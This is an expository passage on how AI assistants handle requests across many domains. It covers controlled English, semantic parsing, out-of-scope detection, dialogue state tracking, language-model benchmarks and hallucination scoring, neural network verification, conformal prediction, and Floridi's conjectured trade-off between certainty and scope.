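- **Template.** "Dear [name], I was sorry to hear about the death of your [relation]" produces a grammatical letter, but the aunt would recognise it as a form letter.

A proof that the tax and chemistry rules are correct would not prevent any of these mistakes.

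### Three ways from English to a query

Requests can be easier to interpret if they are written in a restricted form of English. AURA's question language is a controlled English, in which a basic sentence has a subject, a verb, whatever else the verb requires, and optional modifiers. Gunning and colleagues explain that its guidelines recommend short, single-clause sentences and forbid words such as "probably" and "mostly", because AURA's logic can't represent them. A physics question about how far a car travels while it accelerates becomes four short statements and a question. The first two statements are "A car is driving" and "The initial speed of the car is 12 m/s."

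If a sentence breaks a rule, AURA identifies the problem and advises the user on how to rephrase the sentence. Otherwise it draws its interpretation as a diagram, and the user can rephrase the question if the diagram looks wrong. This check can catch a mistranslation before any reasoning starts.

However, the user now does part of the translation, and some of the meaning can get lost. One exam question asked which two molecules must always be present in the products when a hydrocarbon burns. The version for AURA asked only what the products are. Some people in the evaluation also took shortcuts, so AURA reached the right answer without making all the inferences the full question required. After four hours of training, most newcomers phrased biology and chemistry questions as effectively as experts. They had more trouble with physics, where a question often needs several statements to describe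 the situation.

Semantic parsing translates a user's unrestricted English into a formal query or program. *PyTOD* (Coca, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn each user message into lines of Python. A request for a restaurant in London becomes a function call with the city as one of its arguments. If the assistant later asks what time to book and the user replies "7", the model writes a line that sets the booking time.

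PyTOD runs this code in a simulated environment and uses the result to find mistakes. If the model writes "to_city" for a flight service that has no such field, PyTOD uses another prompt to select the matching field from those available, then replaces the wrong name with the answer, "destination_city". If the assistant has asked for a departure date but the code doesn't contain one, PyTOD uses a further prompt to look for the date in the conversation.

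Coca and colleagues write that their design guarantees a correct action under the assistant's policy if the dialogue state is correct. But a language model produces that state, so the guarantee doesn't cover the hardest part of understanding the request. Running the code can reveal a field that doesn't exist, but a flight search with the wrong city runs without error.

Intent-and-slot dialogue systems also accept free English, but they reduce it to an intent, chosen from a list, and a few values. This makes the output easy to check but limits what it can express. Teng and colleagues' design allows several intents in one message, so it could list both "explain a tax result" and "write a condolence letter", but the list would not show that the explanation belongs inside the letter. A program could express this by passing the result of one function to another, if someone had written a function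 for condolence letters.

### Requests outside the supported set

Most users don't know exactly what an assistant can do, so some of their requests will match none of its intents. A classifier that must choose from a fixed list of intents will pick one anyway. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced the CLINC150 dataset to measure this problem. The dataset contains 22,500 requests for 150 intents in 10 domains (including banking, travel and cooking) and 1,200 requests that match no intent, such as "how are my sports teams doing".

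Even collecting the unsupported requests was difficult. Larson and colleagues gave crowd workers prompts designed to produce them, but only about 69% of the results were out of scope. A developer therefore needs to know the supported intents very well to write good out-of-scope examples.

The 2019 results are now mainly of historical interest. The language model BERT identified the correct intent for at least 96% of supported requests in the main experiments. A different system, Rasa, had the best out-of-scope recall (the share of unsupported requests recognised as unsupported), reaching 66% after training on extra out-of-scope examples.

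In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) tested newer systems on the same dataset. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial language model, the names of the intents but no training examples. It recognised 85.6% of unsupported requests, compared with 58.1% for RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model they trained on labelled examples. RoBERTa did better on supported requests, with 96.0% against Haiku's 89.2%. Over the whole test, each was right about 89% of the time.

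These numbers don't show how often each system rejected requests it should have handled, but we can calculate that from the paper's F1 scores, which combine recall with precision. Precision, the share of rejected requests that were really unsupported, is about 84% for Claude and 98% for RoBERTa. The test had 4,500 supported and 1,000 unsupported requests, so Claude wrongly rejected about 160 supported ones and RoBERTa about 10. But Claude accepted fewer unsupported requests, 144 compared with RoBERTa's 419.

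Which errors matter more depends on the service. Larson and colleagues consider a wrong rejection less serious, because the user can try again or learn what the system supports. This seems right for an assistant that can move money, since accepting a misunderstood request could be costly.

Rodrigues and Vas also tested what happens when an assistant has to serve a new application. They split the 150 intents into two sets of 75 and trained RoBERTa on the first. It scored 96.8% on that set and 0% on the second. Claude, with the relevant list of intents in its prompt, scored 94.3% and 93.9% on the two sets.

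RoBERTa's zero follows from the experiment's design, since the trained classifier can output only the first set's labels. In practice a developer would retrain it. The comparison is still useful because it shows that a new domain requires labelled examples and retraining for RoBERTa, but a new list of names for Claude.

This flexibility came with slower responses, typically 981 milliseconds for Claude compared with 2.4 for RoBERTa. Claude was also less accurate on ATIS, an older set of flight enquiries, scoring 84.1% to RoBERTa's 95.9%. The language model did best in the kind of setting where the first author's company, Celabe, works, which the paper describes as a voice platform where every customer has its own intents. The study tested only one large language model, so the exact figures may not apply to others.

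Better recognition of unsupported requests makes an assistant more reliable but doesn't increase the range of requests it can handle. An assistant without a letter-writing domain would be right to reject the request for the condolence letter, but it still couldn't write the letter.

### When the user changes subject

Routing means choosing which domain should handle each turn. Suppose a router is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, so that a mistake in one turn doesn't make a mistake in another more or less likely. The chance of routing all ten turns of a conversation correctly is then

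0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

About 40% of ten-turn conversations would therefore contain at least one misrouted turn. The router would have to route about 99.5% of turns correctly for 95% of these conversations to have no routing errors.

Errors are unlikely to be independent, because a confusing conversation will probably cause several. At the same average accuracy, clustered errors leave more conversations free of errors. At one extreme, every error falls in a different conversation, and 50% of conversations have no errors. At the other, 5% of conversations have all ten turns misrouted, and 95% have no errors. The 60% figure is towards the lower end of this range.

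Besides choosing the right domain, the assistant has to keep track of facts from earlier turns. To study this, Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues (2018) collected 10,438 written conversations in *MultiWOZ*. In each conversation, one person played a tourist in Cambridge and another played a clerk with access to a database. The conversations cover seven domains, including hotels, restaurants, trains and taxis, and 7,032 of them involve between two and five domains. A tourist might book a hotel and then ask for a restaurant in the same area, with a table for the same group. The assistant has to find the area and the number of people in the earlier turns before it can run the restaurant search.

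In *GEM*, Zhu, Suresh and colleagues (2026) found that one of their models identified the correct slots in 50% of cases when it received only the current turn. This rose to 69% with two turns of history and 72% with the whole conversation.

The usual measure on MultiWOZ is joint goal accuracy, the share of turns at which every value in the dialogue state is correct. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, older systems score between 51.7% (a 2019 system) and 63.8% (a 2023 system). Their own system, which combines small trained models with a language model, reaches 65.2%. The best result from prompting a language model alone was 38.4%, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That model is now several generations old, so its score is a poor guide to what current models can do. It was also given only a few examples of how the dataset records values, while the trained models had learnt from thousands.

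The same Claude run scored 91.5% on joint turn accuracy, which presumably counts only the new information in each turn. If so, Claude got the new information right in most turns, but its occasional mistakes stayed in the record and made later states wrong too.

Joint goal accuracy is a strict measure, so it can understate how useful a system is. Teng and colleagues' model scored 58.7% on one version of MultiWOZ, but it supplied all the information the user asked for in 87.5% of conversations. Many of the incorrect values evidently did little harm, though an incorrect value in a tax calculation could be more serious.

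MultiWOZ also has a fixed list of domains and slots. *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (2026) calls this the "ontology bottleneck", because early systems typically needed new labelled conversations for every new service. The Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset instead gives the system a schema that describes each service's intents and slots in plain language, and tests it on services that did not appear in training. According to Coca and colleagues, 77% of the test conversations involve at least one such service.

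The winning system in the 2019 competition on this dataset reached a joint goal accuracy of 86.5%, but it needed a special rule for one payment service. *An End-to-End Dialogue State Tracking System with Machine Reading Comprehension* (2019) explains that the service had a slot called "amount" for both making and requesting a payment. When a user switched from one to the other, the old amount no longer applied, so the rule cleared the record. The same rule would be a mistake in the conversation with the tax question, because the user later asks for the tax result again.

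Average scores also hide large differences between services. *Candidate Attended Dialogue State Tracking Using BERT* (2026) reports results ranging from 32% for one flight service to 95% for one bank. Its system uses an older language model, so these figures belong with the historical results. Coca and colleagues report that when they published PyTOD in 2025, it achieved the best state tracking on the dataset.

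PyTOD handles interruptions by giving each task a name in the program. If the assistant offers to book a table but the user asks about the weather first, the program suspends the booking and stores the restaurant. When the user returns to the booking, the program resumes it with the restaurant already filled in. If a message is out of scope, the program keeps the current state for the next turn. The same method could store the $30,000 from the tax calculation until the user mentions "the tax result".

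However, both datasets consist mostly of searches, bookings and similar services, which have clear slots and a clear end. They test whether an assistant can carry a restaurant's name from one service to another, which is much easier than combining a tax explanation with condolences.

### Making twenty vocabularies agree

Before an assistant can carry a value from one domain to another, the two domains have to agree on what it means. With n domains there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 20 domains make

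20 × 19 / 2 = 190

pairs whose vocabularies may need reconciling. Many of the pairs will need little work, since tax and chemistry, for example, share few terms beyond numbers and dates. But counting domains can also underestimate the problem. *Domain-Aware Dialogue State Tracker for Multi-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2020) notes that two services in the same domain may use different schemas. The version of the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset it describes has 20 domains but 45 services, which make 990 pairs.

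A shared ontology, a common set of concepts and relations, reduces this work. Developers map each domain to this set once, so 20 domains need 20 mappings, and a new domain adds one mapping instead of 20 pairs. Related domains can overlap substantially. In MultiWOZ, 16 of the 24 slots serve more than one domain. Hotels, restaurants and attractions all have an area, and trains and taxis both have a departure point.

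AURA has a shared ontology too. The scientists who entered its biology, chemistry and physics knowledge all started from one library of general concepts, such as physical objects and attaching one thing to another. They could add concepts themselves but had to ask knowledge engineers for new relations. This kept the vocabulary consistent, but the scientists still depended on the engineers.

Common terms don't remove every difficulty. The payment service used the same word for both of its amounts, but the assistant still had to determine when an old value no longer applied.

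A language model can reconcile some of the names, as in PyTOD, where it matches "to_city" to "destination_city". Developers then don't have to prepare a mapping for every pair of names. But the model chooses each match without a proof that it preserves the meaning.

### Wolfram|Alpha

Wolfram|Alpha, which Stephen Wolfram's company launched in 2009, is probably the strongest example of a single input box that covers many formal domains. Its developers systematically collected data and wrote algorithms to compute with it. Wolfram mentions tables of the properties of millions of species. The program stores the fact that Mars is a planet and can also calculate how Mars moves.

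Wolfram contrasts Wolfram|Alpha with Cyc, which would have to predict a machine's behaviour from a chain of statements about parts that push and pull each other. Wolfram|Alpha turns the problem into equations and solves them. All its domains also use one formal language, in which symbolic expressions can represent formulas, images, networks or series of measurements. This language serves partly as a shared ontology, because the same program can process results from different domains.

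Wolfram says Lenat told him in 2009 that Cycorp had been trying to do something similar for years and that Wolfram had now succeeded. When Lenat later described subjects his team had added to Cyc, Wolfram repeatedly found that his own company already had data and algorithms for them. This is Wolfram's account of his own product, and he never had the chance to try Cyc, so it isn't an independent comparison.

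Wolfram also acknowledges that the program could solve almost any problem given as equations but could not answer a question such as how many marbles Mary has left if she starts with seven and three fall down a drain. The subtraction is trivial, but the program first had to recognise that falling down a drain means losing the marbles. Wolfram had hoped that Cyc could supply this kind of common sense, but the two companies never tried it. His developers added some simple language templates for such problems, which presumably help only when a question resembles one they had anticipated.

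Of the requests in the running conversation, the salt solution suits this approach best because it needs a reliable table and a short formula, and the condolence letter suits it least because it has no quantity to compute.

Even for the salt solution, a computed answer is not a proof, because the user has to trust the data, the program, and the program's interpretation of the question. If the table contains the wrong molar mass for sodium chloride, the concentration will be wrong and nothing in the calculation will reveal the error, just as with a mistyped limit in the tax rules.

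## What language models cover and what can be proved about them

Wolfram's developers had to collect data and write algorithms for every subject that Wolfram|Alpha covers. The developers of a language model train one neural network on text about all subjects together. Such a network can respond to all five requests in the running conversation. But the methods for proving properties of neural networks work on much smaller networks, and only when someone can state the property to prove.

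### One network for every subject

Before training, developers cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network reads the tokens so far and gives a probability for each possible next token. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine what it computes, so that the token that really comes next becomes more probable. For a text of T tokens x₁, …, x_T, training tries to minimise

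L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}),

where the sum runs over all the tokens. If the network gave the correct token a probability of 0.8, that token adds 0.22 to the sum. At a probability of 0.1, it adds 2.30.

The formula has no term for subject matter, so a paragraph of the tax code, a chemistry textbook, a sorting program and a condolence letter all contribute to it in the same way. Covering another domain therefore takes more text but no new rules. Developers then train the network further on example conversations and graded answers, so that it responds to requests instead of just continuing them.

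The domains also share a representation. The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer updates that vector using the vectors of earlier tokens. The word "gain" therefore has one vector in a question about a house sale and another in a question about an amplifier. Many large models send each token through only some of their parameters, but training determines which ones, and developers don't have to list the subjects in advance.

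Training thus produces something that serves as a shared ontology, but nobody wrote it down, so nobody can read through it and confirm that a term keeps its meaning from one subject to the next.

Finally, every request and answer is a sequence of tokens, whether it contains a number, a program or a letter. The model doesn't have to choose a domain or fill in slots before it starts answering. It can still misinterpret a request, but there is no separate router that can send the request to the wrong program.

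This matters most for the user's final request, which is to explain the tax result in the letter to the aunt. The model receives the whole conversation as one sequence, including the $280,000 gain, the $30,000 result, the draft letter and the death of the aunt's husband. It writes the new letter one token at a time, and anything earlier in the sequence can affect each token. It might write, "I'll owe tax on $30,000 of what I made on the house. If you ever think of selling yours, please don't go by my numbers, because the rules are kinder to you for the first two years."

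The first sentence repeats a result from an earlier turn in words that suit the reader. The second applies the rule for surviving spouses and is tactful about why the aunt qualifies.

The model produces right and wrong sentences by the same process, so it could just as fluently tell the aunt that her limit is $250,000. That is the ordinary limit, which presumably appears in the training text far more often than the exception for surviving spouses. The process also doesn't guarantee that the model will copy the $30,000 correctly. Under certain assumptions, predictors of this kind provably have a minimum error rate, though a separate checker can test some individual answers.

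### An exam, office work and hard questions

Humanity's Last Exam is the best-known test of how many academic subjects a model covers. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, it has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects, written by nearly 1,000 specialists, that require graduate-level expertise or very specialised knowledge. The company Artificial Analysis runs such tests independently of the models' developers. In October 2026, its *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* listed Claude Opus 5.5 first with 61.4% and Claude Fable 5.1 second with 59.1%.

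AURA needed a separate knowledge base for each of the three school sciences it covered. One language model now answers most questions on a much harder exam without anyone encoding any subject for it.

The exam contains only questions with a fixed answer. According to Scale Labs, 24% of them are multiple choice. It therefore has no task like the condolence letter, and no question from a user who leaves out how long they owned the house. The score is the share of correct answers, so a confident mistake scores the same as a refusal.

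Open-ended work needs a different kind of test. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, who had an average of 14 years' experience. One task is to make a stage plan for a touring band, showing where five musicians, their microphones and their loudspeakers go. As with the condolence letter, a program could check some of the requirements, but not whether a stage crew can understand the plan at a glance.

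GDPval has no specification to check work against, so it relies on human comparisons. Epoch AI explains that an expert in the field ranks unlabelled work from a model and a human professional. Patwardhan and colleagues found in 2025 that the best models were approaching the professionals in quality.

The newest results compare models only with each other. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* turns blind comparisons into Elo ratings, which are also used for chess players. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points, so the order of these three is uncertain.

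The scale is fixed by a rating of 1600 for another model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On the usual Elo formula, a lead of 266 points means winning

1 / (1 + 10^(−266/400)) ≈ 0.82,

or about 82% of comparisons. This doesn't tell an employer how often the better piece of work is good enough to use, since both could contain the same serious mistake.

GDPval also covers only some kinds of work. Its occupations are mainly digital, and its tasks are what Epoch AI calls "well-specified". *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a paper on the economic value that AI produces per unit of energy, introduces 83 more tasks covering 36 additional occupations, including environmental scientists and purchasing managers. These tasks take an expert a median of 4.0 hours and come with six reference files, while GDPval's take 2.34 hours and come with one. A typical GDPval task is therefore short and clearly defined, whereas much professional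 work consists of finding out what the task should be.

### Wrong answers, refusals and differences between subjects

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, weigh errors against refusals on 6,000 questions covering 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. The instructions tell the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The score is

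100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a),

where c counts correct answers, i incorrect ones, p partly correct ones and a abstentions. A model that is wrong as often as it is right scores 0, and so does one that refuses every question. In the 2025 results, refusing everything would have come fourth out of 36 models.

The hallucination rate, i / (p + i + a), is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct. A model that knows a great deal can still have a high rate. In 2025, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had one of the two highest accuracies, 39%, but a hallucination rate of 81%. It therefore answered about 49 of every 100 questions wrong, and its score works out to roughly −10.

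Scores have risen a great deal since then. The best in 2025 was 4.8, for Claude 4.1 Opus. At the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 54. The two scores come from different question sets, but the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the comparison probably understates the improvement.

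Other models lead on accuracy and hallucination rate. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but a score of 46, so it must answer about 22 questions in a hundred wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 11%. That rate and its score imply about 59 correct and 5 wrong answers per hundred questions, with the rest declined or only partly correct.

Whether Fable or Carbon is more useful depends on how serious a mistake would be. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version might deduct half a point for a wrong answer. Fable would then score 57 and Carbon about 56, which reverses their order. Someone filing a tax return would want to deduct more than a full point, which favours Carbon.

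Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but isn't among the top three on the overall score. Its score is therefore at most 46, so it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. It makes few mistakes partly because it often doesn't answer.

These error rates don't apply directly to everyday use. Jackson and colleagues chose questions only an expert could answer, and gave the models no search engine or other tools. An ordinary user asks easier questions, often to an assistant that can look things up. The questions are also all in English and need only a short, exact answer, and many of the sources are American or British.

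The same model can be much more reliable in one domain than in another. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.1 Opus came first in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 came first in business, and Grok 4 came first in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. A smaller model, Grok 4 Fast, came seventh in science, engineering and mathematics but sixteenth overall.

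These rankings don't show how many more mistakes a model makes in its weak subjects. The paper's domain chart scales its colours separately for each domain, so it shows how a model compares with its competitors in law, but not whether the model is wrong more often in law than in health.

Error rates could differ widely between domains without the difference being visible in the overall rate. If six domains had the same number of questions, a model with an overall error rate of 5% could make no mistakes in five of them and be wrong 30% of the time in the sixth. A user who asks about section 121 needs the error rate for tax law, and even the score for law as a whole may be a poor guide to it.

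All three tests pose their tasks one at a time. They measure how many domains a model covers, but they don't test whether it can carry a result from one subject to another over a long conversation, as the letter to the aunt requires.

### Pushing bounds through a network

A high score on a sample of questions guarantees nothing about the next one. Neural network verification aims to prove a property for every input in a whole set, usually a small region around one example. The most common property is local robustness. For an input x, such as an image written as a list of colour values, and a distance ε, it requires that

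for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i, class(x′) = class(x).

The verifier checks whether the network still puts the image in the same class when no colour value changes by more than ε. Far too many images fall within this limit to test individually, so the verifier calculates with ranges of values.

Take a tiny network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden neurons:

p = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and q = ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

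ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The network answers "A" if p is greater than q, and "B" otherwise. For the input (3, 1), p is 4 and q is 2, so the answer is "A". To prove robustness, a verifier has to show that p − q stays positive throughout the region.

With ε = 0.4, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The first input lies between 2.6 and 3.4, and the second between 0.6 and 1.4.
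2. Their sum lies between 3.2 and 4.8, and their difference between 1.2 and 2.8.
3. Both ranges are positive, so ReLU changes nothing, and these are also the ranges of p and q.
4. The smallest possible p minus the largest possible q is 3.2 − 2.8 = 0.4, which is positive.

The answer is therefore A for every input in the region. With ε = 0.6, the same steps give a smallest p of 2.8 and a largest q of 3.2. Their difference is −0.4, so the proof fails.

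The property still holds, however. The calculation was too pessimistic, because p is smallest when x₁ is 2.4, while q is largest when x₁ is 3.6, and x₁ can't be both at once. A verifier that keeps the formulas can cancel x₁:

p − q = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂.

Since x₂ is at least 0.4, the difference is at least 0.8, and the proof succeeds.

With ε = 1.2, the property is false. The input (3, −0.2) lies in the region and gives p = 2.8 and q = 3.2, so the network outputs B. Anyone can confirm this counterexample by running the network once.

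The general method is called abstract interpretation. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) states that the method is sound if the approximate set contains every value that can occur. Ranges that are too wide can then cause a proof to fail, as in the second case, but can't make a false property pass. The simplest approximation is a box, which has a separate range for each quantity. A zonotope is a more precise shape that can record that two quantities depend on the same input.

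Precise methods are slow, so verifiers often combine them with faster, less precise ones. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes RefineZono, a tool that computes tight bounds with slow methods in a neural network's first layers and looser bounds with faster methods in deeper layers.

ReLU adds a further difficulty. With ε = 1.2, x₁ − x₂ ranges from −0.4 to 4.4, so the neuron might or might not output zero. A verifier can check these two cases separately. With k undecided neurons there are up to 2ᵏ cases, so a network of 300 neurons could have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In practice, the bounds determine which case applies for many of the neurons, and a good tool can resolve whole groups of cases at once.

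### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers compare their tools each year in a public competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools and 3,373 problems in the main track. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems (94%) by combining bounds of the kind described above with case-splitting on a graphics processor.

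Of the settled cases, the tool proved the property in 1,982 and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. The share of counterexamples doesn't measure how often neural networks fail in general, because the benchmarks' designers deliberately included many false properties.

A counterexample deserves more trust than a report that a property holds, because the organisers confirm each counterexample by running it through the network. They don't require tools to back up the other reports with proofs that another program could check. Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a longer-term goal. Until then, most reports that a property holds depend on the verifier having no bugs, and some verifiers have them. The fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, had 94 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had none, although its creators built it in two months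 with Claude Code, a programming assistant based on a language model.

The networks vary widely in size:

| Network | Parameters | Property to prove | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sentence classifiers | about 4,000 each | Every point in a 30-dimensional box gets the same class | 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | about 13,000 each | Ten properties of the turning advice | 186 |
| Two vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The class stays the same if no colour value changes by more than 1/255 | 200 |
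| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | The class stays the same after small changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image | 18 |

The benchmark's vision transformers resemble a language model most closely, because both are built from layers of attention, which combines information from different parts of the input. But they had to be shrunk to two or three layers, and one component replaced, to make verification manageable. The resulting networks classify only about 60% of test images correctly.

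Developers of the largest language models rarely publish parameter counts, but Elon Musk said that Grok 4, which newer models have since replaced, has 3 trillion parameters (Artificial Analysis, 2025). That is about 22,000 times as many as VGG16 and 40 million times as many as the larger vision transformer. Parameter count is only a rough measure of difficulty, since changing one pixel is much easier to analyse than changing all of them, even in the same network.

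### Too much computation and no formula

There are two obstacles to applying these methods to a language model. The first is the amount of computation required. One of the competition's benchmarks comes from an experiment in which α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness problems. The networks were small image classifiers that their developer had trained specifically to be easy to verify, but α,β-CROWN still ran out of time on 2,994 problems.

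Making one of these networks wider raised its ordinary accuracy from 83.5% to 85.4%. But the share of images for which the verifier could prove a correct and stable answer fell from 66.0% to 60.3%, and the share on which it timed out rose from 6.6% to 14.3%. Verification is harder still for a language model, because it produces an answer in hundreds of steps and feeds each token back in. To prove something about the whole letter, a verifier would have to follow every text that the model might plausibly write.

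Better algorithms and hardware may reduce this obstacle. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) reported successes with networks of up to a million neurons in more than thirty layers. But it also noted that most work had been on the robustness of image classifiers, which points to the second obstacle. Most requests have no formula to prove, and faster computers wouldn't change that.

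Robustness makes sense for images because a tiny change to the colours leaves the picture looking the same to a person. Text has no such simple measure of distance. In the tax example, changing "three years" to "one year" alters only a word or two but changes the correct answer, while rewording the whole question should leave the answer the same.

One sentence classifier in the competition, for example, identifies questions in which a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. Its developers generated many rewordings of each sentence and used a language model to turn them into vectors. They then drew the smallest box around those vectors and had the verifiers try to prove that the classifier assigns the same class to every point in the box.

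This guarantee covers only the small classifier. It doesn't cover the language model that produced the vectors or what the chatbot goes on to say, and a new rewording may fall outside the box. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023) describes earlier certificates for other language-processing networks, such as POPQORN, which likewise prove that a label stays the same when the input changes slightly.

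A network can also be robust without being correct. If it mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, a robustness proof would show that it makes the same mistake on all similar images.

These obstacles affect the requests in the running conversation to different degrees. For the tax question, someone could write down a property, for example that a user who meets all the conditions and has a gain of at most $250,000 owes no tax on it, but it is hard to prove that a language model always answers accordingly. If the wording were fixed and gains were in whole dollars, a developer could test all 250,001 versions, provided that the model always gives the same answer to the same question. But users can phrase the question in too many other ways to test them all. The condolence letter has no specification, so there is nothing to prove, even with unlimited computing power.

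### A guarantee from past examples

Conformal prediction gives up certainty for a guarantee that doesn't depend on the size of the network. It uses examples with known answers to work out how broad a system's predictions must be to include the right answer at a chosen rate. Two tools in the competition, NNV and n2v, offer methods of this kind. According to NNV's developers, their method scales better to larger networks but can give only probabilistic guarantees.

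Suppose a developer has 99 tax questions with known answers, and a model that gives a probability to each candidate answer. For each question, the developer calculates an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. The developer uses the 90th lowest score as a threshold. If the threshold is 0.85, the system responds to a new question with every candidate that has a probability of at least 0.15.

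If the new question is of the same kind as the old ones, its error score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. The chance that it is among the lowest 90 is therefore 90%, and in that case the correct answer is in the set. In general, with n examples and an accepted error rate α, the threshold is the score in position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The set then contains the correct answer with a probability of at least 1 − α.

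This also works for a bad model, but the sets are larger. If the system returns only "$30,000", the user has a usable answer, but if it returns both "$0" and "$30,000", it partially abstains by showing the user that the model can't determine which is right.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the old questions and the new one were equally likely to come in any order. Questions drawn at random from the same group of users satisfy it. The assumption can fail when the law changes or a service opens in another country, and it is doubtful within a single conversation, where each question depends on the previous answers.

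Such a change lowered the accuracy of one network in the verification competition. The network recognised 96.5% of German traffic signs, the kind it was trained on, but 88.2% of Belgian signs and 81.5% of Chinese signs, even though the test included only types of sign that also exist in Germany. A threshold based on German signs would give no guarantee for Chinese ones.

The promised rate is also an average over all requests. If 80% of the questions are about tax and the system's sets contain the right answer 95% of the time, while the other 20% are about chemistry and the figure is 70%, the average is

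0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90.

The system meets its 90% guarantee overall, but a chemistry student gets a set without the right answer almost a third of the time. A developer can avoid this by setting a separate threshold for each subject, but then has to collect examples for every subject and route each request to the right one, a step that a language model otherwise doesn't need.

Conformal prediction needs only examples that someone has marked as right or wrong, not a formula for a correct answer. For condolence letters, a developer could ask readers to mark a sample as acceptable or not. Any guarantee would then be about how often similar readers would accept similar letters, so it might not apply to the aunt if she judges letters differently.

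## The proposed law that certainty and scope trade off

The verifiers in the 2026 competition worked on small networks with narrow tasks, while the models that respond to almost any request come without proofs. In *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2025) proposes that certainty and scope limit each other in every AI system, and he expresses the limit as an inequality. If he is right, better engineering won't produce a system as broad as a language model and as dependable as a proof checker.

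Floridi's inequality is false as stated. Generoso Immediato refuted it in a short paper, and a few calculations show that its definitions of certainty and scope don't measure what Floridi intends. These objections don't refute a weaker claim about the effort needed to write specifications and proofs.

### Floridi's inequality

Floridi treats an AI system M as a function f that gives an output f(x) for every input x in a set I. The outputs belong to a set O, and Spec(x) is the correct output for x. He defines certainty as

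C(M) = 1 − sup Pr[f(x) ≠ Spec(x)],

where "sup", the supremum, is the highest error probability over all inputs in I. Suppose a tax program is always right except on one question, which it gets wrong 30% of the time. Its certainty is 0.7, however many other questions it can answer.

He defines scope as

S(M) = K(I) + K(O),

where K is Kolmogorov complexity, roughly the length in bits of the shortest description of a set. Floridi expects S to be low for a calculator that handles single-digit numbers and high for GPT-4.

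The conjecture is that there is a constant k, between 0 and 1 and the same for all systems, such that every "sufficiently expressive" system satisfies

C(M) × S(M) ≤ k.

It follows that a system that never errs (C = 1) must be narrow (S ≤ k), so a broad system (S > k) makes errors that training cannot remove (C < 1).

The original article gave a different formula, 1 − C(M) × S(M) ≥ k, which rearranges to C × S ≤ 1 − k. This doesn't match the corollaries. With k = 0.1, a perfect system could have a scope of up to 0.9, while the first corollary allows only 0.1. Putting brackets around 1 − C is worse, because the worst-case error would then have to be at least k/S. No system could be perfect, and the minimum error would shrink as scope grew. Floridi thanks Alberto Messina for pointing out mistakes in an earlier formulation, and the journal, *Philosophy & Technology*, published a correction.

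Floridi doesn't derive the inequality. He cites related results, including the trade-off between expressiveness and tractability that Cyc's builders faced, the no-free-lunch theorems about learning algorithms, and Rice's theorem about the limits of checking programs. These results make some tension between breadth and proof plausible, but none implies a limit on C × S. Floridi suspects the trade-off between certainty and scope is an empirical regularity.

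Floridi also describes C as the "tightest provable upper bound" on a system's maximum error rate, although proof isn't part of the formula. If a language model happened to answer every possible tax question correctly, its C for those questions would be 1 even if nobody could prove it. The formula is therefore about whether a broad system can always be right, while much of his discussion is about whether anyone can prove that it is.

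### Measuring a set by its shortest description

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a one-line program can print it. A program that prints a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has to contain more or less the whole record.

Most strings cannot be compressed much because there are too few short programs to print them. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻⁷ programs shorter than n − 7 bits. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in 128 can be printed by a program more than seven bits shorter than the string. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015), a survey of the field, uses this argument to show that more than 99% of n-bit strings have a complexity within a fixed distance of n.

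*A Short Introduction to Kolmogorov Complexity* (2010) defines the complexity of a set of strings as the length of the shortest program that prints all its members and then stops. This length depends much more on how regular the set is than on how many members it has.

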